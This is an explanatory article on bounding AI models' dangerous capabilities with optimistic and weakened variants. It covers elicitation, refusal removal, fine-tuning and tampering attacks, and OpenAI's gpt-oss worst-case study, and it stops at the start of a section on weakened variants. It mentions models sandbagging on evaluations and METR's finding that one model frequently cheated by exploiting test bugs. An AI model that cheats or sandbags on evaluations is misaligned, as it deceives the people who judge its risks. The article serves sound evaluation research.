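# Bounding an AI model's dangerous capabilities with optimistic and weakened variants

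## What it means to bracket a model's capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could go, by helping someone or acting on its own, towards serious harm such as a break-in at a hospital's computer network or the making of a pathogen. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, often before a model's release, and compare the results with a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Evaluators can't determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, the numbers that training produces, so they have the model attempt tasks, and the results depend on how well they set up the attempts. One response is to test more than one version. An optimistic variant is a version of the model, or a stand-in for it, that evaluators set up to perform at least as well as the system they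 are judging. A weakened variant is a version or stand-in that they set up to perform no better than that system. The two results form a bracket, and the evaluators argue that the model's true capability lies between them.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question behind such a test as what a model can help a particular actor accomplish. On this account, a model's skill is dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges, so it changes little for an amateur and perhaps more for a state that already has the industry. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for misuse, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm follows also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and which filters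 act on the output.

### A score belongs to a set-up

A model's score depends on its prompts, tools, budget and scoring rule as well as on the model itself, though evaluators usually report it as the model's own. ARC-AGI-3, a harmless benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how large the effect can be. A model plays the games through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one OpenAI model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting for reasoning effort. In a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, its best score was 99.9%.

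An older model had shown the same pattern two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

Smaller details can do similar damage. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes generation limits that cut off a sound response before it reaches the answer, and answer-extraction programs that give different scores to identical text. It asks that a benchmark result state:

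- the generation budget and stopping behaviour;
- the rule for extracting and normalising answers;
- the prompt, scoring path and decoding settings;
- the exact checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) and the slice of tasks;
- the uncertainty that suits the comparison.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra attempts or training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a test setup.

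### True capability, floor and ceiling

If the score moves with the set-up, evaluators need a rule for which set-up counts. True capability is the best performance a stated actor could get from the model on a stated task with a stated budget. For a fixed task:

C(a, b) = the maximum of P(e) over all e in E(a, b)

Here E(a, b) is the set of elicitation methods that actor *a* can use with budget *b*, and P(e) is the model's performance under method *e*, such as its success rate. Under this definition, a model's capability depends on the actor and their budget, so it is different for a teenager with a laptop than for an intelligence service.

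*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, lists three ways in which malicious actors differ: technical skill at elicitation, expertise in the subject (to write good prompts and judge the answers), and computing power. A larger computing budget can by itself increase what a model achieves. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports AISI's estimates of models' time horizon on cyber tasks, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Across frontier models, the horizon rose from about two hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Testers who cap tokens or spending assume that a larger budget would change little, but AISI finds that this assumption has been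 breaking down for frontier models in cyber settings since November 2025.

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commit to at least matching the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. The code, which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants a model's score to reflect what is likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of later enhancement, even if the evaluator has not done all of that work. It presents its guidelines as informed guesses, not backed by a full evaluation.

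A prompt meant to elicit an ability may instead teach it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that can add, and that multiplies after a prompt explains the whole procedure in terms of addition. Under the definition above, it matters less for a risk judgement whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. If the actor could have written that prompt, the result counts towards C(a, b). If the prompt contains expert knowledge that the actor lacks, the method lies outside E(a, b), and the score overstates what this actor could get.

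A floor is the level of capability that the evidence shows the model reaches. One success is enough to establish a floor, because C(a, b) is the maximum performance across the methods in E(a, b), so it is at least as high as the performance any one of them produced. The success must be genuine, and METR warns of memorised solutions and lucky guesses. One success also shows only that the model can do the task, not how often it succeeds. After one success in ten runs, a one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is only about 0.5%.

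Failures are weaker evidence about capability than successes. Ten failures in ten runs show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate of that particular set-up is below about 26%, but they don't rule out success with a different set-up. Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below its true capability because the evaluator did not bring the ability out. The cause may be as simple as a bug that truncates the instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused.

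Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In the original tests of the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws known as buffer overflows. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% result was correct for its set-up and remained a valid lower bound on the model's capability, but as an upper bound it would have been too low by a factor of 14 even for a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the same reasoning still applies.

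A ceiling, or upper bound, is the level that the model does not exceed for a given actor and budget, and it always depends on stated assumptions. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a formal version of this point for discrimination, his term for the ability to tell inputs apart. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can always answer as if it drew fewer, but a model that misses a distinction cannot fake it under exhaustive testing. Behavioural tests can therefore establish a lower bound on discrimination, but not an upper bound unless the model cooperates. The proof covers only one part of capability, because discrimination is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. Researchers disagree about how far further assumptions can justify an upper bound, and Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations cannot establish one at all. *Restricting the Model, Missing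 the System* (2026) argues that a provider should therefore publish its capability results as lower bounds and disclose the elicitation conditions.

### The ordering assumption

A bracket turns two test results into a claim about something nobody has measured. Write L for the performance of the weakened variant and U for that of the optimistic variant. The ordering assumption is that

L ≤ C(a, b) ≤ U

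The lower bound, L ≤ C(a, b), follows from the definition of a maximum if the weakened variant is the same model under a method that the actor could also use. If the variant is a stand-in, such as an older model, the evaluators have to argue for the inequality.

The ceiling always needs an argument. If the evaluators build their optimistic variant entirely from methods the actor could also use, its score is just one of the values over which the maximum is taken, so it is another floor, however hard they worked. To claim a ceiling, they need some advantage over the actor, such as greater skill, a larger budget, permission to fine-tune (to train the model further on the task), or access to a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with requests and not trained to refuse harmful ones. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about misuse testing and add that the advantage lasts only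 while attackers cannot obtain the weights. After a theft or an open release, attackers can do essentially whatever the evaluators can.

The variant an evaluator expects to be weaker can score higher. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". An evaluator who used "none" as the weakened variant and "low" as the optimistic one would have had the lower and upper bounds reversed. In the second harness, "none" scored 96.7% and "low" scored 98.0%, as expected, so an ordering that is correct in one set-up may not hold in another.

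The *Code of Practice for GPAI* contains a rule similar to the ordering assumption. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other things, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on all suitable lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The reference model serves as the optimistic variant here. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. The developer needs a safety margin to account for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. In a bracket, this margin is the distance kept between a measured ceiling and a threshold.

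### Why a confidence interval is not a bracket

A bracket expresses uncertainty about assumptions, such as whether the elicitation was good enough or whether a certain kind of success should count. This differs from a confidence interval, which expresses how much a score might have changed if the evaluators had drawn other tasks of the same kind or repeated the runs.

METR (2026) gives an example of both. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found frequent cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's standard method, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a very wide interval of 13 to 11,400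 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left.

More runs would probably narrow the interval of 5 to 40 hours, but evaluators would still have to decide whether to count a run that extracts the hidden answer as a success. That choice changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR did not call any of the figures robust and based its judgement of the model on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

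Each end of a bracket is a measurement, so each needs its own uncertainty interval. A conservative bracket runs from the lower limit of the interval around L to the upper limit of the interval around U, and it still depends on the ordering assumption.

### From test score to risk

A bracket on a test score matters only for what it implies outside the test. Josh Clymer's essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, defines a capability evaluation by what it produces, which is an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve on some risk metric in a particular deployment. A bracket adds a lower bound. Clymer divides the work into four steps.

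1. **Specify a risk metric.** The evaluators choose the quantity they care about. It might be the share of company networks from which a criminal group could steal protected data with the model's help.
2. **Construct a proxy task.** They build a safe or simplified task to stand in for the dangerous one. *The Last Ones*, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes, would suit this metric: a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps in nine milestones and budgets of up to 100 million tokens.
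3. **Elicit capabilities.** They apply a procedure meant to upper-bound the model's performance on the proxy task and on similar tasks.
4. **Extrapolate.** They use the proxy results to estimate a bound on the original risk metric.

The inference can fail at any step. AISI's account of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, shows problems with the last two. The model's performance on AISI's simulated networks was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so the tests did not establish an upper bound even for the proxy. The networks were also easier targets than real ones. AISI therefore reported a lower bound, that the model is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended business systems once someone has gained access to the network.

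Clymer also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that share the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how far a human adversary could get by modifying the model or interacting with it. Evaluators employ a red team to play the attacker, then compare the team's labour and skill with those of likely adversaries. In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. No team can match the entire machine-learning research community over the coming years, so the argument works best for a stationary deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Developers who keep the model secure can repeat the evaluation as outside methods improve.

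Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that situations in deployment may unlock dangerous behaviour in the model that the tests never triggered, either by accident or because the model was sandbagging (performing below its true capability on the evaluation). Evaluators therefore build a model that represents a pessimistic view of how the real one might behave once deployed. As Barnett and Thiergart observe, only the abilities that people can draw out matter for human misuse, but an autonomous system might use abilities that its testers never found. Even if a red team can draw out more abilities than criminals could, that is no evidence about which undiscovered abilities an autonomous system might use.

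In both cases, the evaluators replace a human or model they do not trust with a substitute that is at least as dangerous, which Redwood Research calls a bounding adversary. An optimistic variant is a bounding adversary expressed as a test configuration.

### Reading a bracket against a threshold

In an invented example, a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that a small criminal group with a fixed budget could use to complete 50% of a suite of 100 intrusion tasks. The developer tests three models and obtains brackets of 10 to 30%, 60 to 80% and 35 to 65%. For now, we assume that the ordering assumption holds for all three.

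The bracket of 10 to 30% puts the ceiling 20 percentage points below the threshold. Sampling noise reduces that margin. On 100 tasks, a standard 95% interval around 30% runs from about 22 to 40%. On 20 tasks, it would run from about 15 to 52%, which includes the threshold, so it would no longer be safe to conclude that the ceiling is below it.

If the bracket is 60 to 80%, the floor is above the threshold. The developer can conclude this without an optimistic variant, because it depends only on the assumption that the weakened variant scores no higher than the model. The margin is thin, though, because the confidence interval around 60% on 100 tasks extends down to about 50%.

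The bracket of 35 to 65% leaves the question open. Its midpoint, 50%, is not a best estimate, because a bracket doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. Repeating the same tests would barely narrow the range. Narrowing it would require variants closer to the real system, or better evidence about how the variants relate to that system. Until then, the developer has to decide whether to act on the lower or the upper bound.

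The cautious end depends on the use. Where the ability can do harm, caution means assuming the high end, and the developer treats the third model as capable of 65%. Now suppose a company wants the same model to scan its code for security flaws and will drop a human review if the model finds at least half of them. Safety relies on the ability here, so the company should assume the low end. With the same three brackets on a code-scanning test:

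| Bracket | Ability could do harm; safeguards required at 50% | Safety relies on the ability; at least 50% needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30% | Below the threshold even at the high end | Too weak to rely on |
| 60 to 80% | Above the threshold even at the low end | Good enough even at the low end |
| 35 to 65% | Treat as 65%: apply the safeguards | Treat as 35%: keep the human review |

The relevant actor also depends on which end of the bracket is being estimated. For the scanner, it is the company's own security team, working with its usual prompts and budget. If the model finds a flaw once in 50 attempts under expert prompting, attackers might use the model to find that flaw, but the team has little assurance that its own scans will find it.

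The company also cannot assume that spending more will raise the low end of the bracket. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared security agents on offensive and defensive work. Success on Cybench, the offensive benchmark, rose with the budget for each task. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score on BOTS v1, the defensive benchmark, at lower cost, and a larger budget did not meaningfully improve results. This is only one pair of benchmarks, but it is reason enough to measure the two abilities separately, and to judge the attacker's use of a model by the top of its bracket and the defender's by the bottom.

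## Building the optimistic variant

Evaluators usually build an optimistic variant in layers. They decide which attacker and budget the bound should cover, remove the model's refusals, train it on the dangerous subject, add tools and extra attempts, and supply hints or expert help. If they can't build a strong enough version, they may substitute a stronger model that someone has already assessed.

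Each layer is an experiment, and a careless experiment can make a technique look better or worse than it is. AISI's elicitation protocol, a checklist for its own research teams, calls for a suitable baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. Researchers also have to keep test questions out of the training data, allow for differences between training and test tasks, and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

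Evaluators may change the prompts and settings from one model to the next, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do, but they must score every model the same way. Both rules appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. The guidance also asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that record, an outsider can't tell whether a team stopped because the score had levelled off or because it had run out of time.

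### Naming the actor and the budget

How strong the variant has to be depends on who might misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among AI developers, bases the amount of elicitation on what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. A sophisticated group might remove a model's safety training, while a less sophisticated one relies on common jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals).

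Evaluators can start by listing the actor's resources: money for computing, time, skill in machine learning, knowledge of the subject, and access to the model (prompts only, a fine-tuning service, or the weights). An optimistic variant should match or beat the actor on each of these. For example, an invented criminal group has $50,000, three months, two programmers and an experienced network intruder, and can only send prompts. An evaluation team with $200,000, five machine-learning engineers and permission to fine-tune is ahead on money, skill and access. If the team has only two weeks and nobody who has broken into a network, it is behind on time and subject knowledge. No formula shows that its advantages make up for this, so its score is not yet an upper bound for that group.

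Once a developer releases a model's weights, a novice who can't fine-tune a model can download a version that someone else has tuned. Evaluators should therefore base the bound on the budget of the strongest actor likely to publish a tuned version.

Elicitation techniques improve after a model is released, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests adding a margin to the assessment or giving it an expiry date. The gap between the model's results with a plain prompt and with the best method found so far gives a rough idea of how large the margin should be. AISI sees some promise in elicitation experiments as a low-cost way to forecast later capabilities.

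*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the implementation of misuse assessments is often opaque. If a developer publishes a capability ceiling without specifying the threat actor and budget, readers can't check which attackers it covers.

### Starting from a helpful-only model

A safety-trained model may refuse a dangerous question it could answer, and the scoring program will count the refusal as a failure. A helpful-only model removes this source of error. The Frontier Model Forum explains that some developers keep such versions purely for assessment, because even actors with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning.

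Removing refusals adds no skill, so a helpful-only model given a poor prompt still won't show its full ability. The training that removes refusals can also damage other abilities. Evaluators can check for damage by giving the released and helpful-only models a harmless test of similar difficulty to the dangerous one. If the released model scores 80% on a general biology exam and the helpful-only model scores 74%, the helpful-only model's score on dangerous questions is probably too low as well.

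Some failures are harder to spot because a model can stop refusing outright but give vague answers that the grader marks as wrong. Evaluators need to read a sample of the answers and count refusals and evasions separately from mistakes.

### Training on the domain

Evaluators who fine-tune the model on the dangerous subject account for actors who would do the same, and have an advantage over actors who can only write prompts. Fine-tuning may bring out knowledge that prompting missed, teach the model to use the field's tools, or add some skill.

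Data often limits how strong an optimistic variant can be. Some actors may hold data that no evaluator can obtain, such as a state weapons programme's laboratory records or a criminal group's unpublished software exploits. A variant trained on public material is then weaker than the actor's version, however much computing power the evaluator used.

The opposite error is overfitting, when a model learns the quirks of a test instead of the skill behind it. An overfitted variant scores very high on the benchmark, which makes the estimate look cautious, but it may do badly on real tasks that differ from the test. Evaluators therefore keep some tasks out of training and base the ceiling on those. Training can also fail to bring out an ability that a model is hiding.

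### Adding tools and attempts

AISI's protocol covers several ways to improve a trained model's performance without changing its weights. Researchers can give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, place it in a scaffold that makes it refine its work, or have several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. An evaluation that leaves them out may therefore greatly underestimate what the model can do.

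The evaluators then examine the failures. They fix poor prompts and broken tools, and for each remaining limitation they ask whether their chosen adversary could get round it. To check their own skill, they can run a harmless general benchmark with the same scaffold. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that a good score is evidence that the prompting and scaffolding also work on the specialised tests. The post also warns about models that can't handle some types of input. A model that can't process images, for example, will do poorly at tasks that need them, and a successor that can may do much better.

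Extra attempts can raise the score quickly. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The extra attempts help only an actor who can recognise a success. An attacker can run a software exploit and see at once whether it works, but an amateur with 20 different laboratory protocols has no quick way to tell which one works.

### Giving hints or expert help

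Evaluators can have the model attempt a task unaided, then with a rough plan, then with part of the solution. These hints simulate help from an actor who understands the subject, or a planning ability that the model might gain later. If the model fails even with a good plan, that is stronger evidence of an upper limit on its capabilities than failure without hints.

A written hint still falls short of a live expert's help, because it follows the route the evaluators thought of and doesn't change when the model gets stuck. Expert red-teaming comes closer, because specialists work with the model as an adversary would. In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group access to the model and compare its performance with that of a group without access. The result applies to people like those in the trial, working for as long as they did. To set an upper bound on what a malicious actor could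 do with the model, the trial needs participants who are at least as skilled and persistent as that actor.

Human help can also make the model look more capable than it is. If a virologist solves the task and the model only formats the notes, the success is due to the virologist. A comparison group without access to the model shows how much of the result people could have achieved anyway.

### Substituting a stronger model

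A developer can avoid building a dangerous variant by comparing its new model with a stronger one that it has already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment, and the EU code's "similarly safe or safer" rule is similar. The developer may argue that the new model is less capable than one it considers safe without safeguards. Or it may argue that the new model is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe, and promise to apply the same safeguards. The second argument doesn't work for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

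The comparison takes little work, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over. If evaluators under-elicited the reference model, they may have wrongly judged it safe, and the new model would then pass because of the same mistake. A model may also have a lower average score than its predecessor on general benchmarks but be more dangerous because of a specific strength, such as the ability to operate a computer or interpret laboratory photographs.

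Both models need equivalent prompts and tools, and the benchmark must be hard enough that neither scores near the maximum. Two models that each score 98% might differ greatly on harder tasks. Even a sound comparison shows only what each model can do by itself. An adversary could use one model for ideas and another for practical details, and so get past an obstacle that neither model could overcome alone.

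### How OpenAI estimated a ceiling for gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used most of these methods on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, before its release in August 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain it, and OpenAI can't withdraw it.

The assumed adversary had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars. This adversary could do substantial further training but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch.

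The team first trained a version that almost never refused, then built two specialised variants. For biology, they trained the model on public, internal and synthetic data, and to search the web while it worked. Some of the data targeted handling errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a program or system to recover a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

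The researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 as their main reference. In biology, they used a helpful-only version to approximate the most an adversary could get from a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. In cybersecurity, they used the production version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

The released gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20% on the same questions, so treating the 0 as a ceiling would have understated the model's capability by more than 20 percentage points. The tuned variant remained below the expert baseline of 54% at finding errors in published protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the other three internal biology tests.

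Tuning improved performance much less in cybersecurity. The variant scored slightly higher on professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. It remained three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The team also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% on these ranges without hints.

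Gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Web access didn't help much either, because the tuned model didn't try to browse 74% of the time and found useful information by browsing only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. The researchers also tried further training on successful solutions and two ways of choosing among several attempts, but none of these added more than four percentage points.

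To estimate what persistence alone might achieve, they fitted a curve to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here pass@k is the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is an inferred success rate per attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. Attempts are fully independent when α is 1, and a lower α means that later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts.

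The number of attempts needed is very sensitive to α. In an invented example, a model that solves 30% of challenges within 12 attempts would need about 47 attempts to reach 75% if α were 1, about 360 if α were 0.4, and about 1,100 if α were 0.3. The researchers call their estimate naive. They add that hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-resourced group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

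### Testing the chain of inference

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after this fine-tuning. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The argument has three links:

1. The assumed adversary could not make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI's tuned variants.
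2. The tuned variants fall below o3 overall.
3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High".

If all three hold, and if the tests represent the real tasks well enough, gpt-oss stays below "High" in the adversary's hands.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might have achieved higher scores than they did. Their training sets were small and incomplete, with good coverage of cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also worked on a near-final checkpoint, not the released one. Their scaffolds gave the model little more than a browser or a terminal, although earlier research had improved results by dividing work among several agents. Better scaffolding alone can multiply a score, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo in Project Naptime. The small gains from the additional methods are some evidence that the score had levelled off, but those methods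 all used similar basic tools.

OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original training data, and an adversary might put it back. To look for signs that this would matter, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two performed similarly on biology, which suggests that restoring the data would not quickly improve gpt-oss. The test is indirect because it compares two different models instead of retraining gpt-oss on the missing documents.

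The first link is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. The biology threshold concerns novices, and OpenAI's team had far more skill, data and computing power than any novice. A novice could still download a version made by a better-resourced group, but only if such a group built and shared one. In cybersecurity, the researchers expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers, and OpenAI's advantage over them is much less certain. The OpenAI model card describes its cyber results as likely lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

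Outside reviewers saw an early draft and details of the data and methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI tested stronger scaffolding in cybersecurity but declined to apply it across all the evaluations because the company expected little further gain.

In biology, whether the variants fell below o3 depends on the test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further automated tests, on which the tuned model performed about as well as o3. The model card reports that SecureBio's wider assessment, which included design tasks and manual red-teaming, placed the tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth. On the tacit-knowledge test, the variant scored one point above o3 in Wallace and colleagues' results but below it in the model card. The researchers warn that the two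 sets of numbers are not exactly comparable, because the card uses the release version.

Sampling noise is large enough to hide such differences. One of the internal biology tests has 52 questions, so a score of 30% has a 95% interval of about 12 percentage points either way. "About as capable as o3" is therefore a safer reading of the biology results than "below o3". That reading can still support the argument, provided o3 was some distance below the threshold.

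The cyber ranges provide almost no evidence about the order, because every model scored zero unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but the model card states that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". Models that scored zero may still succeed occasionally. OpenAI ran 30 trials of each evaluation, and zero successes in 30 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 12 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

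The argument relies on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was safely below the "High" threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered its strongest released models well below that threshold. In biology, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a more recent product, as "High". The comparison with o3 does not establish how far below the threshold o3 was. If the gap was small, a modest shortfall in elicitation would break the argument. OpenAI also used many of the same kinds of test to judge o3, so a weakness in those tests would affect both that judgement and the comparison.

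OpenAI separately claimed that the release would add little to what other open models already offered. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not tune those models. The comparison therefore underestimates what adversaries could get from them and makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. This makes OpenAI's claim more cautious, but it doesn't help show that gpt-oss is below "High". The researchers also warn that a series of releases could each add little and still, over time, push open models past a dangerous level.

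For biology, the study supports only the conclusion that a capable team using the methods and data of mid-2025 did not make gpt-oss clearly stronger than o3. The cyber results show what OpenAI's set-up could achieve, but are weak evidence of the best a specialised group could do.

### Modifying a model to bound what prompts can do

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, its evaluators can modify the model, while outside users can only send prompts. OpenAI didn't have this advantage with gpt-oss, whose weights were public. If modification always elicits at least as much capability as any prompt, evaluators could use it to bound what users might elicit, even with prompts that nobody has invented yet.

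Che, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained it with eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one public model, for 65 models in total. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or its activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text). They measured how much came back with a multiple-choice biology test.

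The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied a prompt attack known only to the researchers affiliated with it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this one on 60 of the 65, so the number of exceptions rose from one to five. A ceiling is supposed to cover prompt attacks from outside the original set, like this one.

Accuracy on the biology test for the original model and three of the unlearned ones was as follows:

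| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned by Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned by Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With representation rerouting, prompts recovered two percentage points, while tampering recovered 40. An evaluator who relied only on prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tamper Attack Resistance was much more robust, but that model's writing was often not fluent, so few people would want to use it.

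Prompting did better than tampering on the original model, which was not one of the 65. The best prompt brought it to 75%, four points above the best tampering result. This is a single model and a small difference, but it is the case closest to an ordinary model with no knowledge removed. Tampering seems to have the greatest advantage over prompting where earlier training has suppressed an ability. Refusal training is one common form of suppression. In a parallel experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning also tended to beat prompting.

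The 65 models all came from one small model, and most were checkpoints from the same few training runs, so 60 successes out of 65 don't imply a 92% chance that the method will work on the next model. The result also depends on taking the better of two fine-tuning attacks for each model, and the two attacks behaved differently from each other.

Che and colleagues predicted worst-case prompt results more accurately when they included tampering attacks. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so many of them probably exploit related weaknesses. This gives some reason to expect that a new prompt attack will resemble the known ones, but it guarantees nothing about an attack that works differently.

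Tampering success on the original biology questions also only weakly predicted results on AISI's own biology evaluation, after the researchers controlled for the general correlation between the two tests. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the tampering for each kind of task. They should also keep the prompt attacks and base the optimistic score on whichever method does best, since the original Llama model would otherwise have had a ceiling below a score it actually reached.

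### Ceilings for 2026 models

Newer models have overtaken the gpt-oss cyber results. In 2025, no model could complete OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. Mythos Preview, however, was still improving on AISI's simulated networks when its budget ran out. The networks differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but evaluators can no longer assume that a frontier model will fail at every multi-step attack.

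Evaluators have better guidance and tools than they did in 2025. *TamperBench*, released in 2026, combines tampering attacks, defences and standard tests in one toolkit, and measures both general ability and harmful compliance after an attack. Researchers can use it to apply the same modifications to many models. This would help with two of the problems above, since Che and colleagues worked with a single base model and OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models.

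The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now offers advice on elicitation, but the advice focuses on automated question-and-answer tests and does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator who follows it should get a better score, but will still have to argue separately that the score is an upper bound.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), helpful-only models, tools and small changes to weights or activations can reduce how much evaluations underestimate risk, but established methods can't provide high-confidence estimates of the worst case.

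Comparison with a stronger model has also become harder to use. *TamperBench* notes that leading closed-model developers have warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that the best open models are only several months behind. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3 because it had judged o3 below "High". If the strongest closed models are above the threshold, a new open model can be weaker than all of them and still be above it. Its developer would need an older reference model below the threshold. The new model may well outperform that one, in which case the developer would have to build and test an optimistic variant of its own.

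## Choosing a weakened variant

A single genuine success establishes a lower bound on a model's capability. Evaluators can usually establish a higher bound by helping the model as much as they can than by weakening it, so they need a reason to weaken it. How they weaken it also matters, because some methods make a model less able and others only make it less willing to answer.

### What a handicap can show

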